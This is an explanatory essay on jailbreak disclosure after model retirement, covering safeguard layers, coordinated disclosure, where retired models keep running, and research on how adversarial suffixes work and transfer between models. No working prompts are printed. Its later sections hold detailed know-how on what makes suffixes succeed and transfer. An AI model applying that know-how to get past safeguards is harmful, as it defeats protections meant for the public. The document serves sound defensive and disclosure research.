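# Should jailbreak details be disclosed after the affected model is retired?

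## What a jailbreak is and what disclosing one involves

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak rewrites such a request, or adds text around it, so that the model answers it anyway. An early example, "Do Anything Now", dates from the first months of ChatGPT. Users could add it to almost any forbidden question, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS.

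People who look for jailbreaks to get them fixed must decide whom to tell and how much. The custom in software security is to tell the maker privately and publish after the maker has fixed the flaw. AI models complicate this because developers replace them often and eventually retire the old ones. A retired model is one that its developer has stopped serving, even if copies survive elsewhere. Nobody can attack a model that no longer runs, but whether there is still a reason for secrecy depends on how jailbreaks work and on exactly what the researcher would publish.

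### What a jailbreak has to get past

The word "safeguards" covers every layer that blocks misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses four kinds for Claude Fable 5:

- safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse;
- classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and stop the dangerous ones;
- access controls, which limit who can use the model and for what;
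- monitoring, which looks for patterns of abuse after the fact.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy "defence-in-depth": any one layer will sometimes fail, so developers combine several.

Extra layers of safeguards make jailbreaking take more effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two leading systems released six months apart. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed ten minutes to get through the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get through the second's. The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspects no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance.

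Only the safety training is part of the model. A developer can change the other layers without changing the model, or keep them when a new model replaces it. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the fix was a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

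After a model is retired, a jailbreak that exploited a weak filter may still work wherever that filter is in use. If the jailbreak instead exploited the old model's training, a better filter may stop it from working against a successor (a later model from the same developer).

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so the developer cannot recall or patch the copies. As UK AISI points out, people who run a copy themselves can also switch off the monitoring and cheaply remove the trained refusals.

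### How well it works, and on what

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak's effectiveness by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when the attacker uses the jailbreak. If a researcher tries 200 such requests and gets 150 real answers, the rate is 75%.

Deciding what counts as an answer is difficult. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, reviewed the scoring rules of existing tests and concluded that their success rates are hard to compare. One test relies partly on finding stock refusal phrases. Another uses a language model to label the answer safe or unsafe, and a third also scores how specific and convincing the answer is. A vague reply that avoids refusing could pass the first test but fail the third.

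Automated graders also make mistakes. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the non-profit FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), checked its graders against 600 responses that people had labelled. The graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks, so success rates measured this way are probably too low.

A success rate also needs a baseline. The eight open-weight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of harmful requests without a jailbreak and 18.65% with one. Reporting only the second figure would considerably overstate the jailbreaks' effect.

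A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. This is easy to confuse with transfer, in which a jailbreak made for one model also works on another. UK AISI defines universality "for a given model", so a universal jailbreak may work on one model or many. Davies, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe, as opposed to a single instance of a model saying something toxic. Authors differ on how broad a jailbreak must be to count as universal. Timm and colleagues require it to succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, while CNAS has in mind requests that may come from unrelated fields.

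FAR.AI's results show that a jailbreak can be universal on one model without being universal on another. The team tested the same combinations of mostly public techniques on flagship models of July 2026. Of 500 combinations that an expert had assembled, 385 were universal on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none was universal on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For a retired model, transfer is the first thing to consider, because even a universal jailbreak does no harm if it works only on a model nobody can reach. If the jailbreak does transfer, its universality determines how much harm it can do.

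Jailbreaks also differ in how people make them. A written jailbreak uses ordinary language, often as a reusable template that works with any request. An adversarial suffix is a string, often gibberish to a human reader, found by a computer search. Adding it to a request makes a model more likely to comply. The two kinds may not transfer equally well to other models, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

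### What "the details" can mean

A researcher who talks of publishing the details of a jailbreak may mean any of four things:

1. The results: that the jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how often it works.
2. The technique: the general class of method, such as role-play.
3. The prompt: the working text or string, which a reader could copy.
4. The output: the harmful material that the model produced.

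Results are usually the safest part to release, though an attacker can use them to pick the weakest target. Maple and colleagues published an overall grade for each system, along with figures for each type of harm pooled across systems. They withheld each system's figures for each type of harm because they could not yet calculate reliable margins of error for them.

Many researchers describe a jailbreak's technique but withhold the exact prompt. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of attacks on commercial models, names the framing strategies that succeeded but not their wording, on the ground that exact templates could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. CNAS also distinguishes technique from prompt in its proposal to grade jailbreaks by how many people can obtain them.

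The line between a jailbreak prompt and the technique behind it is not firm. Timm and colleagues expect a widely shared prompt to become less effective because developers block that exact text, whereas the mechanism behind it carries over to new wording. The technique may therefore stay useful to attackers longer than the prompt does. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published descriptions of jailbreaks into runnable attacks, which suggests that withholding the prompt delays attackers less than it used to.

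Some researchers do release prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the open collection of prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test suite, and defends it as a starting point for training models to resist attack. *Blind Compliance* (2026) reproduces a jailbreak whose creator had already taken public credit for it. It does so partly because the analysis required the text and partly because jailbreaking communities already circulate such prompts freely. The second reason is strong for jailbreaks already in circulation, but it doesn't apply to one that only its finder and the developer know.

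Retiring a model does not make the output of a jailbreak, such as working instructions for a weapon, any less dangerous. Timm and colleagues printed only abridged examples and sent the unredacted transcripts to the affected companies. The dispute over retired models is therefore about whether to disclose the technique and, above all, the prompt.

### Coordinated disclosure, and why retirement seems to satisfy it

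Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developers privately first and publishing after a fix or an agreed embargo period. Typically, the finder reports the flaw, the developer confirms it and prepares a fix, and the two sides agree on a date for the announcement. A third party may mediate, as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done for software since 1988. If the developer does not respond, the finder may publish anyway once the proposed time has run out, according to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*. CERT/CC avoids the older term "responsible disclosure" because finders and vendors each use the word "responsible" to accuse the other side.

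The fix comes first because telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives, as CERT/CC explains. But attackers may discover the same flaw independently during a long embargo, and an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners.

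Jailbreaks have already gone through this process. Cullen (2025), writing for CERT/CC, documented two that outside reporters had found and that affected several companies. Various vendors changed their services to block them. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, replied that it considered the problem a traditional jailbreak, with no leak of internal information. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres for AI because failures may transfer between models, and *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI flaws, treats flaws shared by several systems as particularly hard to coordinate. If two of five affected companies have repaired their models, it is not obvious that the embargo should end.

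Retirement seems to meet the condition better than a patch does. An embargo protects people who use a flawed product or could be harmed by it. When a developer shuts down a model that ran only on its own servers, no exposed product remains. After a software patch, by contrast, customers who haven't installed the update still run the flawed version. Shutting down a model also stops every jailbreak attempt against it, while the repair to Fable 5 still let a small fraction through.

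Retiring a model differs from patching it because retirement removes the product without repairing the flaw. To make a patch, the developer has to work on the weakness, and may then be able to protect its other models. But a developer can retire a model to save money without having looked at the jailbreak. If the successor or a competitor's model has the same weakness, publishing the jailbreak after retirement means publishing it before a fix.

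### Three answers, and who gives them

One answer is to publish everything once the model is retired. The norms of computer security support this, since a full public disclosure in that field normally includes working code for defenders to study. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of a sample of peer-reviewed papers on attacks against language technology were in effect closed-source, which can leave defenders at a disadvantage.

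The middle answer is to publish the results and withhold the prompt. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes something close to this for any jailbreak. After a fix or a disclosure period, researchers could describe their work at a high level, while full prompts and harmful outputs stayed confidential. People who agree on this can still disagree about how precisely to describe the technique.

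The third answer is to keep the details private indefinitely. The terms of Anthropic's bounty programme, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, forbid participants to disclose "even resolved" jailbreaks without consent. The main argument for indefinite secrecy is that publication cannot be undone.

The decision to disclose rarely belongs to one party. An outside researcher usually has the prompt first and can publish it alone unless a contract forbids it. The developer knows what the successor shares with the retired model, but it also has a reputation to protect. Government evaluators such as AISI have their own jailbreaks, and CNAS wants US agencies to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them across the industry and authorise public disclosure. Journals and conferences decide what a paper must contain. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes one compromise, in which peer reviewers and affected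 companies receive full transcripts in confidence and the public receives edited ones. These parties do not have equal power, because anyone who has the prompt can release it and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Maple and colleagues therefore treated every disclosure decision as irreversible.

Disclosure cannot be undone, so it makes sense to establish which systems it could expose before weighing its harms and benefits. The first step is to find out what still runs after the retirement, including surviving copies of the model. The second is to review the general evidence on whether jailbreaks transfer to other models, separately for adversarial suffixes and written jailbreaks. That evidence cannot settle a particular case, so someone then has to test the jailbreak in question on models still in use.

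Those results make it possible to estimate the uplift, meaning what an attacker could do with a jailbroken model beyond what other available tools already allow, and to weigh it against what defenders and the public would learn. The software industry has long dealt with a similar problem in end-of-life software, which people may still use after its maker stops providing security fixes. The remaining choice is what to release, to whom and when.

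## What is still running after a model is retired

A retirement date applies to one service, and most popular models run on several. A developer may offer a model in its own chat app, license it to cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. These services can close months apart, and some copies of a model can outlast all of them.

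### From notice to shutdown

Developers usually announce a retirement in advance. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes four stages. An active model has full support, and a legacy model gets no further updates. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for most models and three for specialised variants. A preview version may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods.

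A model can remain available after its developer deprecates it. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it was deprecating two versions of GPT-4o in its API, but both will remain available until 14 January 2027. Publishing a jailbreak for either version before then would expose a product that people still use.

Access narrows before a model is retired. Google Cloud blocks new access to its own models a month before they retire. On Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for renting out models from many developers, new customers cannot use a legacy model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. An attacker without an account then has fewer ways to reach the model. But an existing customer may have built a public chatbot on it, and anyone who uses that chatbot can still reach the model.

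After a model is shut down, requests sent to its name may go to a newer model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements. A response to a request for the old model therefore doesn't show that it is still running. If a jailbreak sent to a redirected name works, the weakness is in the newer model.

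### Why the closing dates differ

Companies often remove a model from their chat app long before they remove it from the API. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API at the time, so developers will have had it for eleven more months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to disappear from the menu in Anthropic's chat app on 15 May 2026, according to the blogger Hong in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*. Anthropic retired it from the API on 30 November, and AWS plans to keep serving it until 8 April 2027. By then, someone who used the model only in the app could believe it had been gone for almost a year.

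Some cloud providers decide when to stop offering a model themselves. Anthropic's retirement dates cover the platforms it operates, including some inside other companies' clouds, but not Amazon Bedrock or the version of Claude that Google manages. Amazon's and Google's clouds each offer Claude through two services, so the same model can have different end dates within one cloud.

Even within one company, a model's retirement date may differ between services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a question on Google's developer forum, a customer noticed that Google had announced no shutdown date for the model in the Gemini API but listed 20 October 2026 for its enterprise cloud service. The customer could not tell whether this was a mistake or a difference in policy. According to Releasebot, the model was still available through the Gemini API on 1 December.

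### What can outlast the public service

Customers sometimes fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples to produce a separate version with its own name. On the large commercial services, these versions don't last longer than the original. OpenAI shuts them down on the same schedule as the base model. AWS lets customers keep using their custom versions and create new deployments of them during the legacy period, but tells them to move to another model before the end-of-life date.

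A retired model may also keep running under a private arrangement. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date. On Bedrock, requests fail after the end-of-life date unless the customer has a private agreement with the model's provider. Google appears to offer something similar. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer describes a notice that the model would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October 2026, and asks whether it would remain available in Canada throughout that period. Outsiders have no dependable way to find such deployments, so the researcher has to ask the developer. Such a deployment probably exposes few people to attack if only a company's staff can use it, and many more if the company has put the model behind a public website.

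The developer may also keep the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, which are needed to run it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from now on, for at least as long as the company exists. An attacker can't use a jailbreak on a stored model unless someone runs the model again or steals its weights. But Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

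OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it because some paying users wanted more time to move their work and preferred the older model. A researcher who had treated the first withdrawal as the end of an embargo would have published a jailbreak for a model that was about to return. The developer could put newer filters in front of a restored model, which would block some old jailbreaks but not necessarily all.

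Some developers later publish an old model's weights. The maker of the Grok models, then called xAI, published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, a year after the model's release. An old jailbreak can then be used against copies of the model running on services that the original developer doesn't control.

Finally, other people may have trained new models on the retired model's answers, a practice called distillation. In 2023, researchers at Stanford made a model called Alpaca by training a small Meta model on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but this didn't affect Alpaca. Although a distilled model has a different base and may have no filters, it can still inherit behavior from the original, including tendencies to refuse or comply. Its makers don't have to tell the original developer that it exists.

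### Open-weight models do not retire

Even if a developer stops updating and hosting an open-weight model and takes down the download page, people who already have the files can keep using them and pass them on. For example, AWS lists 7 July 2026 as the end of life for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but that is only the date Amazon stopped offering it on Bedrock.

People who run their own copy also gain little from a published jailbreak. They can already leave out the filters and train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, which UK AISI considers cheap.

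A jailbreak for an open-weight model is useful to people who use someone else's copy. If a shop builds a customer-service chatbot on Llama, its visitors can't change the weights or switch off the filters, so a jailbreak may be their only way past the safeguards. The shop may go on using the model for years, and it would not be protected if Meta declared the model obsolete or Amazon stopped renting it out. Retirement is therefore a poor reason to change a disclosure decision for an open-weight model, because the jailbreak is about as dangerous the day after retirement as it was the day before.

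### What a successor may inherit

Even after a model is completely shut down, the developer's newer models are still running, and they may share parts with the old one. The most fundamental of these is the base model, which comes from the first and longest stage of training, when a system learns to predict large amounts of text. A developer can build several models on the same base. If a jailbreak depends on how that base processes an unusual kind of text, the next model built on it may process that text the same way.

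A developer can also build a new base model and reuse the safety data, the examples that taught the old model what to refuse. Any kind of request those examples missed could remain a weak spot in the new model. Classifiers are the easiest part to carry over, but an attacker who gets past an old classifier must still get past the new model's own refusals.

Inheritance can also help defenders. If the developer knew about the jailbreak, it may have added examples of it to the successor's training or adjusted a classifier, which may make the successor safer. The version number doesn't show whether the developer did this.

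The recommended replacement is also a poor guide to which models were built from the retired one, because the recommendation is meant to help customers choose what to use next. Anthropic now suggests Claude Opus 4.8 to former users of Claude 2, which it retired in July 2025, and Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a model from its faster Flash line.

The developer knows which parts of a retired model are still in use. It could tell a researcher whether anything now in service shares the part that the jailbreak exploited, without revealing how it trains its models. A "no" would be useful but not decisive, because developers don't always understand why a jailbreak works. If the developer doesn't answer, the researcher has only the tests they can run and general evidence about how jailbreaks transfer between models.

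### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, service by service

Retiring a model can take months, as it did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Amazon began offering the model on 24 February 2025, according to AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). Anthropic announced its deprecation on 28 October that year. Two days later, Amazon gave it legacy status and told customers to move off it before 28 April 2026, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*.

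The April date did not apply everywhere. The May 2026 edition of AWS's *Model lifecycle* still listed the model as running in two regions reserved for the US government, and by November AWS was also listing end dates for Mumbai and London. Two more dates appear in Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* and in *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* from Snowflake, a data company that offers other developers' models to its customers.

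| Where customers could use it | Scheduled end |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | 19 February 2026 |
| Snowflake | 28 April 2026 |
| Google Cloud, existing customers only | 11 May 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock, US government regions | 30 July 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock, Mumbai and London | 13 November 2026 |

The last date falls nearly nine months after the first. Amazon moved the model to legacy status in Mumbai and London only on 10 October 2026. It then allowed about five weeks before retirement, although its general policy is to allow at least six months. The dated entry for a region is therefore better evidence of the retirement date than the general policy.

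A researcher who published a jailbreak on 19 February, when Anthropic retired the model, would have exposed customers on all the other services in the table. By December 2026, every date in the table had passed. But AWS warns that its lists include only regions with an announced end date and that a model can remain active in other regions, so a careful researcher would still check those. Private agreements could also keep the model running. Anthropic has promised to keep the model's weights but has not released them to the public, so there should be no copies beyond its control.

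The later Sonnet models are a bigger concern. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 are all active, and Sonnet 4.5 remains on Bedrock until April 2027. If a jailbreak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also works on any of them, retiring 3.7 has done little to make publication safe.

### A checklist before relying on a retirement

1. Find out whether the developer has only announced the retirement or has completed it, and on which services.
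2. Check the chat app, the API and each cloud provider separately, including regional and government services. Check again just before publishing, because dates change.
3. Send a harmless request to the old model name. If an answer comes back, find out which model produced it.
4. Ask the developer about private deployments and about any plan to restore the model or release its weights.
5. Look for downloadable copies, and for models that other people trained on its answers.
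6. Ask which current models share its base, safety data or classifiers. Without a clear answer, assume that the jailbreak may work on them until someone has tested it.

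## Whether computer-optimised suffixes carry over to other models

Much of the general evidence on whether jailbreaks transfer between models concerns adversarial suffixes, which are strings found by computer search. In 2023 a few of them worked on chatbots from several companies, which suggested that one published string could endanger many models. Later tests mostly found less transfer, though the method for making suffixes has stayed effective longer than the suffixes themselves. An old suffix on its own is now unlikely to do much against a large commercial model, but it may still work on close relatives of the model it was made for, and on older or lightly protected models.

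### How a suffix works

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. A model that refuses usually does so in its first few words. If the reply instead opens by agreeing to the request, the model tends to go on to answer it. The search therefore tries changes to the suffix and keeps those that make an agreeable opening more likely, without aiming at any particular harmful text.

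An attacker can optimise a suffix to produce an agreeable opening without knowing the full answer in advance. Such an opening is much the same whatever the request, so one suffix may work for many requests.

A string tuned on one request and one model may depend on quirks of both. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this by tuning each string on several requests and several open models at once, so a change that helped with only one request on one model counted for little. They hoped that a string that worked on every model in the search would also work on other models, including commercial ones whose internals they could not see.

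One obstacle to transfer is that models process text in chunks called tokens, and two models may split the same string differently. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) compared six models and found that, on average, only 49.0% of one model's tokens existed in another's vocabulary. Suffixes tuned on several models scored 84.0% on a measure of how consistently different models split them, against 81.1% for suffixes tuned on one. This difference is in the expected direction but too small to explain much of the transfer.

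The search that Zou and colleagues used requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders normally run it on open-weight models. A suffix that jailbreaks a commercial model has therefore usually transferred once already, from an open model. That open model remains available after the commercial one is retired, and anyone can use it to generate more suffixes.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues tuned their suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models, using 388 harmful requests.

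| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column gives the combined rates. The team used three short suffixes and a long one made by joining them, and counted a request as a success if any of the four worked. A combined rate can be much higher than the rate for any one suffix. For example, if three suffixes each work on a different 30 requests out of 100, each has a rate of 30% and their combined rate is 90%.

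The combined rate is a fair measure of the danger from publishing the whole set, because an attacker can also try every string. The middle column is a better guide for a researcher who has one suffix. The PaLM 2 figures are also on the high side, because the team checked eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful.

As optimisation continued, the suffix kept working better on the models used to tune it, but its success on commercial models rose and then fell. Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffix might be overfitting to peculiarities of the source models. A suffix highly optimised for one model may therefore be less effective against other models than a less optimised version.

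The paper also suggested why GPT-3.5 did so badly. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, which made it in some sense a distilled copy, and research on image recognition had already shown that attacks transfer well between distilled models. The paper proposed testing this with similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. In one of its experiments, a suffix tuned on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a set of commercial models. Because that figure is an average, it doesn't show whether the suffix did especially well on Claude.

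If the explanation is right, models trained on a retired model's answers deserve particular attention, because a suffix made for the retired model might work on them even if it fails on the developer's own successor model.

### A stricter test of the same method

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how reliably the method produces suffixes that transfer. They used 13 open models and made three suffixes for each source model or combination of source models. They then measured how much adding a suffix changed the success rate on each target model, averaged over the three suffixes.

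Meade and colleagues also changed the scoring. They used Llama Guard, a classifier that judges whether an answer is harmful, whereas the earlier test had looked for stock refusal phrases.

Suffixes optimised on the same source models that Zou and colleagues used produced an average gain of zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. All three had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco 7B, which had not had this training. But they failed on OpenChat 3.5, which also lacked it, so preference training can't fully explain the failures.

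Meade and colleagues next tuned suffixes directly on preference-trained models. Suffixes made for the 7B version of Llama 2 did not transfer reliably to the 13B version, or the other way round, even though the two differ mainly in size. But many of these suffixes were weak to begin with. Those made for the 13B version raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points, which left little to transfer. The team also stopped each search after 24 hours, and some had not succeeded by then. An attacker who searched for longer might do better, although the team believes it already used more computing power than an average attacker has.

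In another experiment, they distilled the preference-trained Llama 2 7B by training a Llama 2 base model on its answers. The copy refused almost all plain harmful requests, giving harmful answers to an average of 0.2% across five sets of requests. Yet the search found effective suffixes for the copy much faster than for the original. A model distilled from a retired one may therefore be easier to jailbreak than the retired model was, even if it seems to refuse plain harmful requests just as reliably.

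### Why the two papers are compatible

Meade and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. They reproduced some of the earlier results, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that the method seldom finds a suffix that transfers to preference-trained models, not that no such suffix can exist.

The papers differ mainly in what they count. Zou and colleagues showed that transfer is possible by reporting the best suffix or the combined result of several, while Meade and colleagues showed how often to expect it by averaging over repeated attempts. If one suffix in three works on 60% of requests and the other two never work, the best result is 60% and the average is 20%. Meade and colleagues also used stricter scoring and more preference-trained targets, which lowered their figures further.

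Someone deciding whether to publish a particular suffix needs both results. The average is the better starting guess for a suffix that nobody has tried on other models, but it is a poor guess for one that has already jailbroken several commercial models, because that suffix is one of the exceptions.

### Why some suffixes work more widely than others

Two later studies looked inside models to see what the stronger suffixes have in common. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each tuned on a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests and the strongest on between 20% and 60%, so a suffix can be fairly universal without being designed to be.

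To explain the difference, the team examined the formatting markers that a chat model reads just before it replies, which signal its turn to answer. When the team stopped the suffix from influencing those markers, nearly all the successful jailbreaks failed. Copying the model's activity at the markers from successful attempts into failed ones turned most of the failures into successes. Strong suffixes dominated the processing at this point, leaving the harmful request with very little influence there. More universal suffixes dominated it more.

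These findings concern different requests to the same model. Other chat models use similar markers, and the team confirmed its main results on a Qwen and a Llama model, but this doesn't mean that a suffix that dominates one model will dominate another. The study also suggests a repair, since damping the effect at least halved the success of the attacks and did little harm to the model's ordinary use. A developer could apply this repair to a successor without having seen the particular suffix.

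Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied how these suffixes transfer between requests and between models. They built on earlier work showing that models have a "refusal direction", which researchers find by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the model's activity makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

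The team generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and measured how far each suffix pushed a request away from refusal. On all four models, a stronger push made a suffix more likely to work on requests it had not been tuned for. How close the new request was in meaning to the original one mattered much less. So a paper that demonstrates a suffix only on a mild request does little to keep readers from using it on a dangerous one.

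Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 1B, the better protected of the two models compared, worked on Qwen 2.5 3B more often than Qwen suffixes worked on Llama. When Llama suffixes were tried on Qwen, the strength of the push again predicted success. Too few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama to analyse.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found a similar pattern in entries to a public competition. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. These were attempts to hijack AI agents, so they are only indirect evidence about suffixes.

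Successors often resist attack better than the models they replace, which makes it harder for an old suffix to transfer to them. A suffix that broke a well-protected model is more worrying, because other developers may still be running weaker models that it could also break. Testing the suffix only on the successor would not show whether those models are vulnerable.

### Old suffixes on later models

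Luo and Han (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how suffixes age in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They took two suffixes from Zou and colleagues' public code collection and made three more with the same method, using Vicuna and Llama 2. For each of 100 harmful requests, they made 15 attempts with the suffixes and 15 without, and counted a success if any attempt produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Plain requests | With the five suffixes |
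|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% |

The first two rows are partly tests of suffixes on the models they came from. The other four are tests of transfer, and among these the suffixes help most on GPT-3.5. Luo and Han used a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024, about six months after Zou and colleagues published. Zou and colleagues had warned the companies, so they expected the examples in their paper to stop working. The method clearly still worked on GPT-3.5, but the table can't show whether the published strings did, because it pools them with new ones.

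The suffixes added 8 percentage points on GPT-4o and nothing on Claude Sonnet 4, where the apparent fall of three requests out of 100 could easily be chance. The result for Llama 3.1 is the most worrying for successor models, since suffixes from Vicuna and Llama 2 raised that model's rate by 18 points. Luo and Han left the strongest commercial models out of the main study, partly because almost every attack failed on them in pilot runs.

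Newer methods of making suffixes show a similar gap. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an improved search that used Vicuna to produce a single suffix. The suffix worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success remained low on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini Flash models. After three years of better methods, GPT-3.5 was still the easiest of these models to attack, as expected if its relationship to Vicuna matters.

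Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested more recent commercial models in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. They tuned strings on Qwen3 4B, kept the cases in which the strings worked, and tried them on seven other models. The strings succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hijacking an agent's task is different from overcoming a refusal, so the exact rates may not carry over to jailbreaks, but the sharp drop outside the Qwen family agrees with the results for suffixes.

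### Relatives and open models

Even within a model family, transfer is hard to predict. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports tests of harmless suffixes that make a model answer in German. Models have no safeguard against this, so the tests show more simply whether a suffix's effect carries over. A suffix that worked on 90% of prompts on Gemma 2 2B worked on 65% on the older Gemma 1.1 2B but only 5% on the larger Gemma 2 9B. One made for Qwen3 1.7B worked on 95% of prompts on both that model and the older Qwen2.5 1.5B, but on 60% on Qwen3 4B.

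Each of these rates is based on 20 prompts, so a single prompt changes it by 5 percentage points. Both comparisons between generations tested suffixes from a newer model on an older one, the reverse of what happens after a retirement. Still, the results show that a change in size within one generation can matter more than a change of generation. An old suffix may therefore be less likely to work on a successor that is also much larger than the model it replaces.

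How well suffixes transfer between families of open models depends heavily on the target and the requests. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 jailbreaks that used suffixes from 20 source models. Those from other models succeeded in 36% of attempts against Mistral 7B. With a different set of requests and five source models, the rate on Mistral was 11.8%, and the combined rate across five target models was 5.3%. A researcher who tests a suffix on only one set of requests could therefore misjudge its danger by a factor of three.

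The same study describes a defence that makes a model's internal handling of harmful requests less like another model's. The defence cut transfer to 1.1% or less on all five targets without training on any suffixes, but it would not protect copies of an open-weight model that are already in use.

### Filters, and suffixes inside longer prompts

A typical suffix is gibberish, so a common type of filter that measures how improbable a piece of text is can often catch it. In Luo and Han's tests, this filter cut the success rate of a newer kind of suffix on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 from 93–94% to 1–2%. An old suffix may therefore fail against a commercial service even when the underlying model is still vulnerable.

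The study also tested a jailbreak that other researchers had published in 2024, which combined a suffix with a written template. The filter had no effect on it. Within 15 attempts, this jailbreak got Claude Sonnet 4 to give harmful answers to 44% of requests, compared with 5% for plain requests. On GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, it succeeded on 74% of a different set of requests, while the newer kind of suffix alone succeeded on 2%.

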